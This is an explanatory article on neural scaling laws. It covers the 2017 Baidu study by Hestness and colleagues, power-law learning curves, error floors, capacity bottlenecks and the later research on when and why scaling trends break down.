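# Where neural scaling laws stop holding: the 2017 Hestness study and the forecasting of AI capability

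## Learning curves, power laws and the ways a trend can fail

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a neural network's performance from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Because large models are expensive, an AI developer can train a series of small ones, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to estimate how a much larger model will perform before paying for it. The usual reference point is *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, which found that error falls along a simple curve, called a power law, as training data grows. Extending the curve works only while the law holds, and the law can fail in several quite different ways.

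### Error, loss and what goes into training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function fits a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or text, called the training set. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. So a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

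A network with enough parameters can memorize its training set, so its performance on those examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. The more useful measure is generalization error, which is how often, or how badly, the model is wrong on examples outside the training set. Researchers estimate it by holding some examples out of training and testing the model on them.

For language models the standard measure is a loss called cross-entropy. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, then over n tokens

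L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. If the probability is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and if it is always 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress across AI developers, which means comparing cross-entropy losses.

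### Learning curves and two plots that resemble them

A learning curve plots generalization error against the size of the training set. An experimenter trains a model on 1,000 examples and measures its error, then trains a new model from scratch on 10,000, and so on. The error depends partly on which examples are chosen, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve by the average error over all training sets of a given size.

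Many papers also use "learning curve" for a plot of one model's error during one training run, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. The two plots look alike, but Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain why their meanings differ. In a single run, the model goes through a fixed data set repeatedly, so a training curve shows how much the model can extract from a constant amount of information, whereas that amount grows along a learning curve. A flat training curve may mean only that the run has finished, and is no evidence about how much ten times the data would help.

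A third kind of plot has the calendar date on the horizontal axis. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plot the losses of OpenAI models against their release dates. Data, model size, compute and training methods can all change between releases, so a bend in the plot is not enough to show which of them caused it.

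### The power law

The simplest formula for a learning curve is

ε(m) = αm^β

where ε is the generalization error, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and β is a negative number called the scaling exponent. Its defining property is that multiplying m by a fixed factor always multiplies ε by another fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Take β = −0.3. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.3, which is 0.501, so the error halves. If it is 0.40 with 1,000 examples, it is 0.20 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000.

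On ordinary axes this curve drops steeply and then seems to level off, because each tenfold increase in data brings a smaller absolute gain: 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5. It is easy to take that for a breakdown, but the law is holding perfectly. Log-log axes remove the illusion. On them, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as long as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

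log ε = log α + β log m

which is a straight line with slope β. Departures from the law then show up as departures from straightness.

The exponent largely determines how much more data a given improvement requires. With β = −0.5, a value that older theory often predicts, halving the error takes four times as much data. It takes ten times as much with β = −0.3, and about 20,000 times as much with β = −0.07, at the shallow end of the range that Hestness and colleagues measured. The same form of law works with parameters or compute in place of data. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling a language model's parameters multiplies its loss by about 0.95, provided nothing else is limiting its performance.

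Viering and Loog complain that deep-learning studies of this kind mostly did not test other formulas, and they consider the power law only a good candidate. They also collect cases in which a learner gets worse with more data. Mohr and van Rijn regard such cases as exceptions, and error does fall with more data on most learning curves.

### Adding a floor

Under a pure power law, error approaches zero, which is possible for few real tasks. Text is the clearest example, because the next word can't always be known. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that even a perfect language model would have some loss. If two continuations are equally likely at some position, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. More training can lower that loss by 0.51, to 0.69,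 but no further.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes this split as an exact identity:

loss = H(Y|X) + E[KL(P‖Q)]

The term H(Y|X) is the irreducible error, or floor. It is the entropy of the answer Y given the input X, which measures how unpredictable the answer remains to an ideal predictor. The other term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the reducible loss. It is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities Q differ from the true probabilities P. Error rates have floors too, and wrong labels in the data can raise them.

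To allow for a floor, the formula gains a constant:

ε(m) = αm^β + γ

With the earlier example and a floor of γ = 0.05, the numbers become:

| Training examples | Error without a floor | Error with a floor of 0.05 | Slope since the previous row, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 | |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
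| 10 million | 0.025 | 0.075 | −0.12 |
| 100 million | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | −0.08 |

The line bends gradually, starting long before the error gets close to 0.05. The slope at any point is β times the reducible share of the error. At 1 million examples, half the error is reducible, so the slope is −0.15 even though β is still −0.3. Subtracting 0.05 from every error makes the line straight again, which is why researchers often plot only the reducible part.

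The early bend is so slight that a forecaster could miss it. A straight line through the first and third errors, 0.45 and 0.15, passes quite close to the second. Extending the line to 100 million examples gives a predicted error of about 0.03. The true error is more than twice that, and the prediction is below the floor, the lowest error the model can approach with any amount of data.

The constant γ also has more than one meaning. Hestness and colleagues introduce it for a model of fixed size, as the error that remains when the model has used up its capacity, so a bigger model would have a lower γ. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fit the same kind of formula to models of images, video and mathematics, and read their constant as an estimate of the entropy of the data, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. We cannot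 tell from the formula alone which reading is right. A constant can even improve the fit when the error could in principle fall to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the networks reconstruct the internal signals of a language model and could in principle do so perfectly if they were large enough, yet the curve fitted substantially less well without a constant. The paper proposes an explanation but does not claim to understand the constant fully.

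### Four things people call a breakdown

People who say scaling has broken down may mean that error has not yet started to fall, that some fixed resource has become a bottleneck, that error has reached its floor, or that loss is still falling but the ability they care about is not improving with it. The first three change the learning curve. The fourth leaves the curve unchanged but makes it less useful for forecasting that ability.

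A late start happens when the training set is too small to learn anything useful from. With 1,000 equally common kinds of object to tell apart, a guess is wrong 99.9% of the time, and giving every kind the same probability yields a loss of 6.9. Hestness and colleagues call this stretch the small data region, and their image classifiers stayed in it until the training set had roughly 25 pictures of each kind. The curve is flat in this region, so a straight line fitted to it would predict that more data never helps. That forecast would be wrong for any task where the power law begins at a somewhat larger training set.

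Bottlenecks occur when one resource grows while another stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues found steady improvement when parameters and data grew together, and diminishing returns when either was held constant. By their fitted formula for model size, a model with 100 million parameters levels off at a loss of about 2.83 nats per token, however much text it trains on, while one with 1 billion parameters levels off at about 2.38. Anyone who trained only the smaller model would have seen the curve flatten because of the model's size, not because of a limit in language itself. Data can also be the bottleneck. They estimate that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

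At the floor, adding more of any resource no longer reduces the error. Henighan and colleagues judged that models with a billion parameters had come close to this floor for web photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. A floor and a bottleneck can look identical on a graph, but researchers can tell them apart by increasing the resource that was fixed and seeing whether the error drops. If the curve has reached the floor, only changing the problem can lower the error further, for instance by giving the model more informative inputs.

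Unlike the other failures, the gap between loss and ability can appear even when the loss curve is perfectly straight. Loss is an average over probabilities, while users usually care whether an answer is right. For example, two models might take a test with two options per question, each picking the option it rates more likely. Model A gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets every question right, with a loss of 0.51. Model B gives the correct option 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth. Its loss is only 0.10, but it gets one question in ten wrong. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, warns for related reasons against blindly trusting perplexity to choose between models.

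Loss can also level off while performance on a related task keeps improving. Henighan and colleagues further trained image-generation models to classify images. Classification kept improving along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had started to level off. They suggest that the last small reductions in loss may carry much of the meaning in an image, in which case a flattening loss curve would understate what further scaling brings.

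## What the 2017 Baidu study measured

Before 2017, theorists had derived power laws for idealized learning machines, and a few experimenters had plotted learning curves for single tasks. Hestness and colleagues used one method to measure learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found a power law in all four, but the exponents were much closer to zero than theory predicted, and nothing they tried changed the exponent for a given task. Later researchers confirmed that many routine changes to a network or its data leave the exponent unchanged, but they also found exceptions.

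### Earlier theory and measurements

The theoretical exponents depend on simple assumptions about the learner and its training labels. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) derives an exponent of −1 for noise-free labels when exactly one setting of the machine's parameters is correct, and −2 when a whole range of settings is correct. With noisy labels, the exponent is −0.5 if the machine always gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers are partly random, the exponent is −1 again, but error falls towards a floor instead of zero. *A universal theorem on learning curves* (Amari, 1993) proves that in noise-free two-way classification a measure of error approaches d/t, where d is the number of parameters and t the number of examples. This holds for any architecture, so a network with a different d could raise or lower the curve without changing its slope.

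Hestness and colleagues illustrate the −0.5 exponent with a program that estimates a coin's chance of heads by counting. After 100 flips of a fair coin, the estimate is off by about 0.04 on average, and after 10,000 flips by about 0.004. A hundred times the data cuts the error tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.5.

Experiments on real tasks were rarer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the choice between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could train on a billion words without labelling any by hand. That was a thousand times more text than anyone had used for this problem. All four of the simple learning programs they tested were still improving at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the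 same amount. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divide their money between better algorithms and more data.

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, ran a similar study for vision, using 300 million pictures with automatically generated labels, about 20% of which were wrong. They reported that performance on tasks such as finding objects in a picture rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that large networks gained more from the extra pictures than small ones did. The logarithmic trend cannot continue indefinitely because, as Viering and Loog point out, the score has a maximum and a logarithm eventually passes any maximum. Over a limited range, though, a logarithm is easy to confuse with a curve that stays below the maximum.

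### How the study worked

For each task, the Baidu researchers went through roughly the same steps:

1. They chose a network design that had recently achieved a leading result on a large data set, and reproduced that result.
2. They shuffled the training set and cut it into shards of increasing size, for example 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the whole, over two to three orders of magnitude. Shuffling makes it likely that a small shard has the same mix of examples as the full set.
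3. They removed regularization (techniques that discourage memorization) where it might reduce a network's effective capacity. They wanted to know how large a network each shard really needed.
4. On the smallest shard, they trained networks with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the one with the lowest error on new examples.
5. For each larger shard, they scaled up the previous best size and searched among the candidates. In most cases they also searched over the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update).
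6. They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

The experiments used roughly 50 years of time on GPUs, the chips developers use to train networks, and the longest runs took six weeks.

Choosing the best model size for every shard, in step 5, has a large effect on the result. The composite curve is not limited by a fixed model size, so it follows a power law over a wider range of dataset sizes. Choosing the size this way is also closer to what developers do in practice. In translation, the curves for networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters fitted a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, while the composite curve had an exponent of only about −0.128.

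The fixed-size fits include a constant that accounts for the flattening, which leaves a steeper power law. The composite fit has no constant, so any floor on the task's error pulls its exponent towards zero. Its shallower curve therefore does not mean that growing the network slows learning. Viering and Loog mention a later study that included a constant when fitting error rates and found exponents of −0.3 and −0.7, larger in magnitude than Baidu's.

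### The exponents and what they cost

The networks in the table include LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one item at a time and retain information from earlier items. Recurrent highway networks do the same with a different internal structure. ResNets are image networks with connections that skip over layers. Top-1 error is how often a network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is how often the right answer is not among its five best guesses.

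| Task | Training data | Networks | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | 4.5 million sentence pairs | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Up to 40% of a billion-word collection | LSTM, recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Up to 4% of the same collection | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
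| Image classification | Up to 800 pictures of each of ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object | ResNet | Top-1 error | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | Same | ResNet | Top-5 error | −0.488 | 4 times |
| Speech recognition | Up to 11,940 hours of speech | Deep Speech 2, attention model | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |

The translation figure is a projection, since errors on the larger shards deviated from the trend. The two ImageNet rows come from the same networks and pictures, yet one exponent is more than 50% larger than the other. An exponent therefore depends on both the task and how it is scored, so we should be careful about comparing exponents across rows that use different measures.

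The Baidu study also didn't test whether other formulas fitted its results better than a power law, as they sometimes did in older research. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 data sets. In 86 of them, some simple formula fitted the learning curve well. An exponential curve was the best fit in 64 cases and a power law in only 13. Neural networks may behave differently from decision trees, but nobody can rule out the other formulas without testing them on neural networks.

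The last column of the table follows from the power law. If error is proportional to m^β, then halving it requires multiplying the data by a factor k for which k^β = ½, so

k = 2^(1/|β|)

Halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for speech, where the exponent is 0.299 (2^(1/0.299)), and about 36,000 times as much for words, where it is 0.066 (2^(1/0.066)). A speech developer with 12,000 hours of recordings would need about 120,000 hours, and a language-model developer with a billion words would need about 36 trillion.

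When the exponent is this close to zero, a small error in measuring it changes the factor a great deal. The text of the Baidu paper gives −0.0656 for all the word models, to within 1%, but its summary table lists −0.070 for the recurrent highway network. With −0.070, the factor is 20,000 instead of 36,000.

Comparing language modelling with speech recognition also exaggerates how badly language modelling scales, because cross-entropy is a logarithm. Halving a loss of 4 nats to 2 raises the typical probability of the right word from about 2% to about 14%, a much bigger change than halving an error rate. Ten times the data would cut the loss from 4 to about 3.4 and perplexity from 55 to 31. If more than half of the loss is irreducible, no amount of data could halve it, and the figure of 36,000 would not apply.

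More data also calls for a bigger network. The best number of parameters grew as a power of the amount of data, with these exponents:

| Network | Exponent for model size | Parameters needed for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, images | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Two-layer LSTM and recurrent highway network, words | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| Four-layer LSTM, words | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Recurrent highway network, characters, SGD optimizer | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
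| Recurrent highway network, characters, Adam optimizer | 0.92 | 8.3 times |

All the exponents are below 1, so the size of the best network grows more slowly than its training set. For speech, the researchers tried too few sizes to give a meaningful exponent.

Halving the word-level loss would take 36,000 times the data and about 1,400 times the parameters. By the rule that training operations are proportional to parameters times tokens, that means some 50 million times the compute. For top-1 error on images, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 34. A forecaster who looked only at the data column would badly underestimate the compute needed for language.

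### Whether anything changes the slope

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture or optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates) shifts the learning curve down but does not change its slope. They based this on only a few comparisons. In word-level language modeling, LSTMs with two and four layers and a recurrent highway network had nearly the same exponent, although the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one. In character-level modeling, they trained the same kind of network with two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The exponents were −0.0936 and −0.0954, and Adam's curve was about 5% lower. In speech recognition, the two network designs had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Translation and image classification provided no comparison because each was tested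 with only one family of network. Nearly all the evidence comes from recurrent networks, and none comes from the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Whether the slope changes matters for forecasting because it determines whether small tests predict large ones. If the exponent stays at −0.094, lowering the curve by 5% has the same effect as using about 1.7 times the data, at every scale. A developer could then compare two designs on a small data set and trust the result on a large one, as the Baidu researchers recommended. If the slopes differ, the advantage grows or shrinks with scale, and the ranking may reverse. Such reversals happen elsewhere in machine learning. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of decision trees with logistic regression, a much simpler method, in which the two learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets.

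The best later support for Baidu's conclusion comes from translation. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) measured 20 learning curves on up to 512 million sentence pairs, about a hundred times Baidu's translation data. An exponent of about 0.28 (the paper omits the minus sign) fit a standard transformer, a GPT-style transformer, and a hybrid with an LSTM in its second half. Filtering poor sentence pairs out of web text did not change the exponent. By the fitted constants, about 1.8 times as much unfiltered text is as good as the best-filtered text, at least until the network runs out of capacity. Adding random noise did not change the exponent either, but it raised the loss at which the curves levelled off, so more data could not always make up for it.

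They fitted one shared exponent to each group of curves and judged that it described them all well, so they could have missed small differences in slope. Their exponent of 0.28 is more than twice Baidu's 0.128, but they measured loss instead of wrong tokens, and their formula includes a term for the network's limited capacity. Baidu's fixed-size fits, which had such a term, gave values similar to theirs.

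Bansal and colleagues did find one change that lowered the exponent. It fell from about 0.28 to 0.19 when they replaced the human-written English sentences with machine translations of the German ones. At the lower exponent, halving the loss takes about 38 times as much data, rather than 12 times. A better machine translator reduced the loss but did not restore the exponent. They suggest that a translator's mistakes are harmful because they are systematic, whereas random noise can in principle average out. Banko and Brill had met a similar problem in 2001. When their programs labelled extra text themselves, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, but dropped to 95.9% as the amount of this text grew. With correct labels, it reached 98.8%.

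Hestness and colleagues guessed that beating the power law would require changing the data set so that each new example added more information. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) by pruning data, which means ranking the examples by difficulty and training on only some of them. Their theory describes a single artificial neuron that learns to imitate another. If the same fraction of the hardest examples is always kept, error drops quickly at first and then follows a power law with the old exponent. But if the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, error can fall exponentially, so that adding a fixed number of examples always cuts it by the same factor. In experiments with ResNets on three image collections, including ImageNet, error did fall faster than a power law.

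The horizontal axis in those plots shows only the number of examples kept after pruning. The pool has to grow faster than the kept set, so pruning saves training compute but does not reduce the need for raw data. Pruning also requires an accurate ranking of the examples. In the theory, if the neuron that ranks them points 10 degrees away from the correct direction, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and the curve returns to a power law. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Sorscher and colleagues found that most of the ranking methods they tried on ImageNet worked poorly, and the good ones let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

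*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic. It argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which prevents them from beating the power law. This is a serious objection because the theory requires keeping a tiny, well-chosen fraction. Pruning has shown that the exponent depends partly on picking examples at random, but not yet that developers can beat the power law at the scale of a language model's training set.

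Most recent studies plot loss against compute instead of data, and two methods with equal slopes against data can have different slopes against compute. In Baidu's character models, Adam and SGD had almost the same exponent for data, but the size of the best network grew faster with data under Adam. If compute is proportional to parameters times characters, loss falls as compute to the power −0.050 with Adam and −0.053 with SGD. This difference is tiny, but people remember the results as showing no difference.

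The difference between LSTMs and transformers is much larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both at sizes between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Different exponents would produce a widening gap like this. The transformer's slope barely changed when they undid four refinements made since 2017, or when they switched between Adam and SGD. These models are very small, so extrapolating the gap to modern scales is risky. Recurrence itself is probably not the handicap, because *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer for the same compute.

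The slope can also change when the architecture builds in a fact about the task. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites research by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, its forces rotate with it, and networks with this rule built in have different exponents for parameters, data and compute. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) describes the change as an improvement. Language has no equally simple symmetry, so it's unclear how far this result applies to language models.

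**Changing the optimizer.** Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer had a large effect on the exponent for model size in random-feature regression, a simplified stand-in for network training. The exponent was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with natural gradient descent, which rescales its steps to suit the shape of the problem. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models, and the evidence so far suggests that it mostly does not. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* describes earlier work that fits five language-model optimizers with the same exponents and a constant efficiency factor for each. The paper itself finds that the optimizer changes some exponents, but these describe the network's internal representations, not its loss.

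The two sides of the dispute came closest to confronting each other directly in 2026. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), published in June, proposes that wide classes of architecture share fixed exponents and differ only in their constants. It predicts that looping a transformer, which means running the same layers several times, should not change the exponents unless it changes the underlying mechanism. In September, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested looped models, among others, in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). They tuned each architecture separately, because poor tuning at larger sizes can look like a worse exponent. Reusing the same weights in every loop did not by itself improve the exponent, in line with the June prediction. Making the network deeper partway through training did improve it. Adding an operation between blocks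 of layers, which rescales the signal and adds back an earlier one, also improved it, but by less.

The growing network's advantage increases gradually with compute. At 10^20 operations, the standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues then trained a growing network with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times more compute than any run in their fit, and its loss matched the prediction. At that scale the advantage was 1.8 times. They project 2.7 times at 10^25 operations, or about 11% more for each tenfold increase in compute. The same network matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. Most of that saving presumably comes from other advances since 2020, because a standard transformer trained with their recipe needs less than twice as much compute as the growing network. A forecaster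 who assumed a fixed exponent, and so a constant advantage of 1.8, would underestimate the projected advantage at 10^25 operations by a third.

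## Where the 2017 curves left the trend

A scaling exponent describes only the straight part of a learning curve. Hestness and colleagues sketched the whole curve on log-log axes, with a flat small data region at the start, a straight power-law region in the middle and a flat irreducible error region, or floor, at the end. The sketch is schematic, and their measurements at Baidu support only the first two regions. Several measured curves flattened or drifted above the trend on the largest training sets, but the researchers attributed this to the size of the networks, their training settings and the available hardware, not to a floor.

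### Too little data to beat guessing

The evidence for the small data region comes from the ImageNet classifiers, which Baidu trained on as little as one image per object class. Below about 25 images per class, they did no better than guessing. Their loss was even higher than if they had given every class the same probability, which can happen when a network assigns high probability to wrong answers.

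The figure of 25 depended on the training recipe. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet from scratch on 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 pictures of each kind. Its first guess was right 23.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With 2% of ImageNet, its accuracy was 34.8%. They had tuned the network's depth, regularization and optimizer for small data sets, and they rotated, sheared and recolored the training pictures. The Baidu researchers made milder changes to their pictures and used no weight regularization.

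The error of Hénaff's networks fell from 76.9% when trained on 1% of ImageNet to 19.8% when trained on all of it. The average slope was −0.29, close to the −0.309 that Baidu measured above its threshold. The slope varied between −0.23 and −0.40 from one data size to the next, so the curve is not a clean power law, but it has no flat stretch at 13 images per class.

Other results suggest that poor tuning is part of the problem with small data sets. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) compared an ordinary network with eight specialized methods for learning from few images. After they carefully tuned the ordinary network's learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), it beat all but one of the specialized methods.

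A learning curve can also start flat because the model is badly initialized or badly tuned. Hestness and colleagues found that some such models did no better than guessing, even with enough data to be in the power-law region, and called this an accuracy cliff. It complicates their advice to compare new designs on small data sets, because a good design with bad settings can look worthless there. They warned researchers to take great care in choosing a "large enough" training set, and left the method for choosing one to future work.

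Making the model bigger doesn't necessarily help when data is this scarce. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained speech models with 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters to transcribe and translate many languages. Translation into English improved with model size for four of the five languages they plotted. The exception was Japanese, for which they had only one hour of translated speech.

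What counts as guessing also depends on the task. *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models* (2023) studies models that re-rank the transcripts proposed by another speech recognizer. For these models, the equivalent of guessing is an error rate no lower than that recognizer's, which may already be quite good.

### Networks that ran out of capacity

At the large-data end of the curve, the clearest departures from the trend came from networks of fixed size. In speech recognition, a Deep Speech 2 network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million parameters kept improving until around 860 hours. About 3.5 times the parameters therefore let the network benefit from about five times the data. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for longer still. All three were tested on the same validation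 set, so the error at which the smallest one leveled off can't have been the lowest possible error for the task.

Droppo and Elibol of Amazon found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021). They trained 21 transformers with 2 to 11 layers to predict the next fraction of a second of sound, using 134 to 23,000 hours of speech. Their fitted curves for the different model sizes first follow a shared line determined by the amount of data, then level off one by one, starting with the smallest model.

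Capacity also explains why, in translation, the same sentence pairs gave exponents of −0.36 and −0.30 for two fixed networks but only −0.128 for the best network at each data size. The sums below use invented numbers to show how this can happen. In each sum, the first number is the error that more data could remove, and the second is the constant left over when the network has used up its capacity.

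| Training tokens | Small network | Medium network | Large network | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52 | 0.48 + 0.13 = 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 million | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36 | 0.24 + 0.13 = 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 100 million | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 | 0.12 + 0.13 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

For each network, the part of the error that more data can remove halves with every tenfold increase in data, an exponent of −0.3. But the lowest error across networks falls by only about 30% each time, an exponent of roughly −0.15. A bigger network lowers the constant part of the error but raises the removable part, because it has more parameters to learn from the same data.

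The general version takes a little algebra. Suppose a network with N parameters, trained on m examples, has the error

ε(m, N) = A·N^p·m^(−b) + C·N^(−q)

where A, C, p, q and b are positive constants. For a fixed N, this is a power law with exponent −b, plus a constant. Choosing the N that minimizes the error for each m makes N grow as m^(b/(p+q)), and the best error then falls as

ε ∝ m^(−bq/(p+q))

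This is a power law with no constant, and its exponent is always closer to zero than −b. The factor q/(p+q) is the share of the best network's error that more data could still remove. On this account, Baidu's translation exponents imply a share of about 36% to 43% (0.128 divided by 0.36 or 0.30), with the rest of the error coming from limited capacity. This estimate is rough because the −0.128 is itself a projection and part of the constant could be irreducible error.

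A forecaster therefore has to know which curve to extend. The fixed-size curve, with its constant, correctly predicts that the same network will soon stop improving. For a developer who plans to train a bigger network, the curve of best networks is the right one to extend. The fixed-size curve would greatly underestimate that developer's progress, and dropping its constant while keeping its steep exponent would greatly overestimate it.

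### Drift that better settings repaired

Some curves left their trend even as the networks grew. Baidu's word-level language models began to drift above the trend at 10% of the billion-word collection, and its character-level models at 2%. The researchers responded by testing the training settings more thoroughly. For large models whose settings they had held fixed, raising the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. The retuned word models were on the trend or just above it. Hestness and colleagues inferred that searching the settings further would probably close the rest of the gap, but did not show this.

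One reason for the drift is that the best settings change with the amount of data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), which Hestness co-wrote while at the chip company Cerebras, reports that the best batch size for transformers grows roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.4, whatever the size of the model. Baidu's word-level experiments used from 0.1% to 40% of the collection, a 400-fold range. If the same rule held for those older networks, the best batch size at the top of the range would be about 11 times that at the bottom. Anyone who kept the original batch size would see the curve bend even if nothing was wrong with the data or the architecture.

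Even a small bend can matter. In one set of runs by Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, a transformer with 610 million parameters reached a loss of 2.563 with the best batch size. A batch a quarter as large gave 2.595, and one eight times as large gave 2.649, which is 3.4% above the best result. On a curve as shallow as Baidu's word-level one, making up that 3.4% would take about 1.7 times as much data.

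If researchers dismiss every point above the line as a tuning failure, however, no result could count against the power law. Poor tuning is a convincing explanation for the word models because retuning brought them back towards the line. It is less convincing for translation, where errors also drifted upwards on the larger data sets. The researchers blamed that drift on optimization and limited capacity, and said that getting closer to the trend would take a more exhaustive search.

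In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 drifted off the trend on the larger data sets. The attention model, which was easier to optimize at that scale, did better on the same recordings, so Deep Speech 2 can't have reached the irreducible error.

Developers now use a similar check within a single training run. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, divide each model's training loss by its final loss and plot the result against the fraction of training completed. If they match the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the span of training over which the optimizer averages its updates, the curves for small and large models nearly coincide. A small model's curve can then serve as a reference for a large one. (During a run the final loss is still unknown, so they estimate it by aligning the early part of the two curves.)

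Comparing training runs with a reference helped the team find a fault in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model's raw loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but the run had begun to depart from the reference at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The cause was a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only when the computers processed data in batches of certain sizes. After the team fixed the code and restarted from before the departure, the run followed the reference closely.

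The check is sensitive. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that badly scaled settings can visibly separate the curves even when they make the scaling law only slightly worse. Not every departure means that the model is getting worse at its task. Some of the larger models that Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues trained left the reference late in training because their loss on the training data was falling faster than expected, but their loss on new text was still in line with projections.

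### The floor that no real application reached

Baidu's experiments ended mainly because of hardware limits, which the researchers reached on the largest data sets in every domain. Most often, the largest networks did not fit in a GPU's memory. The six-week runs also left little time for repeated tuning. Both problems make a curve stop or bend at the data sizes where it would be most interesting to look for an error floor.

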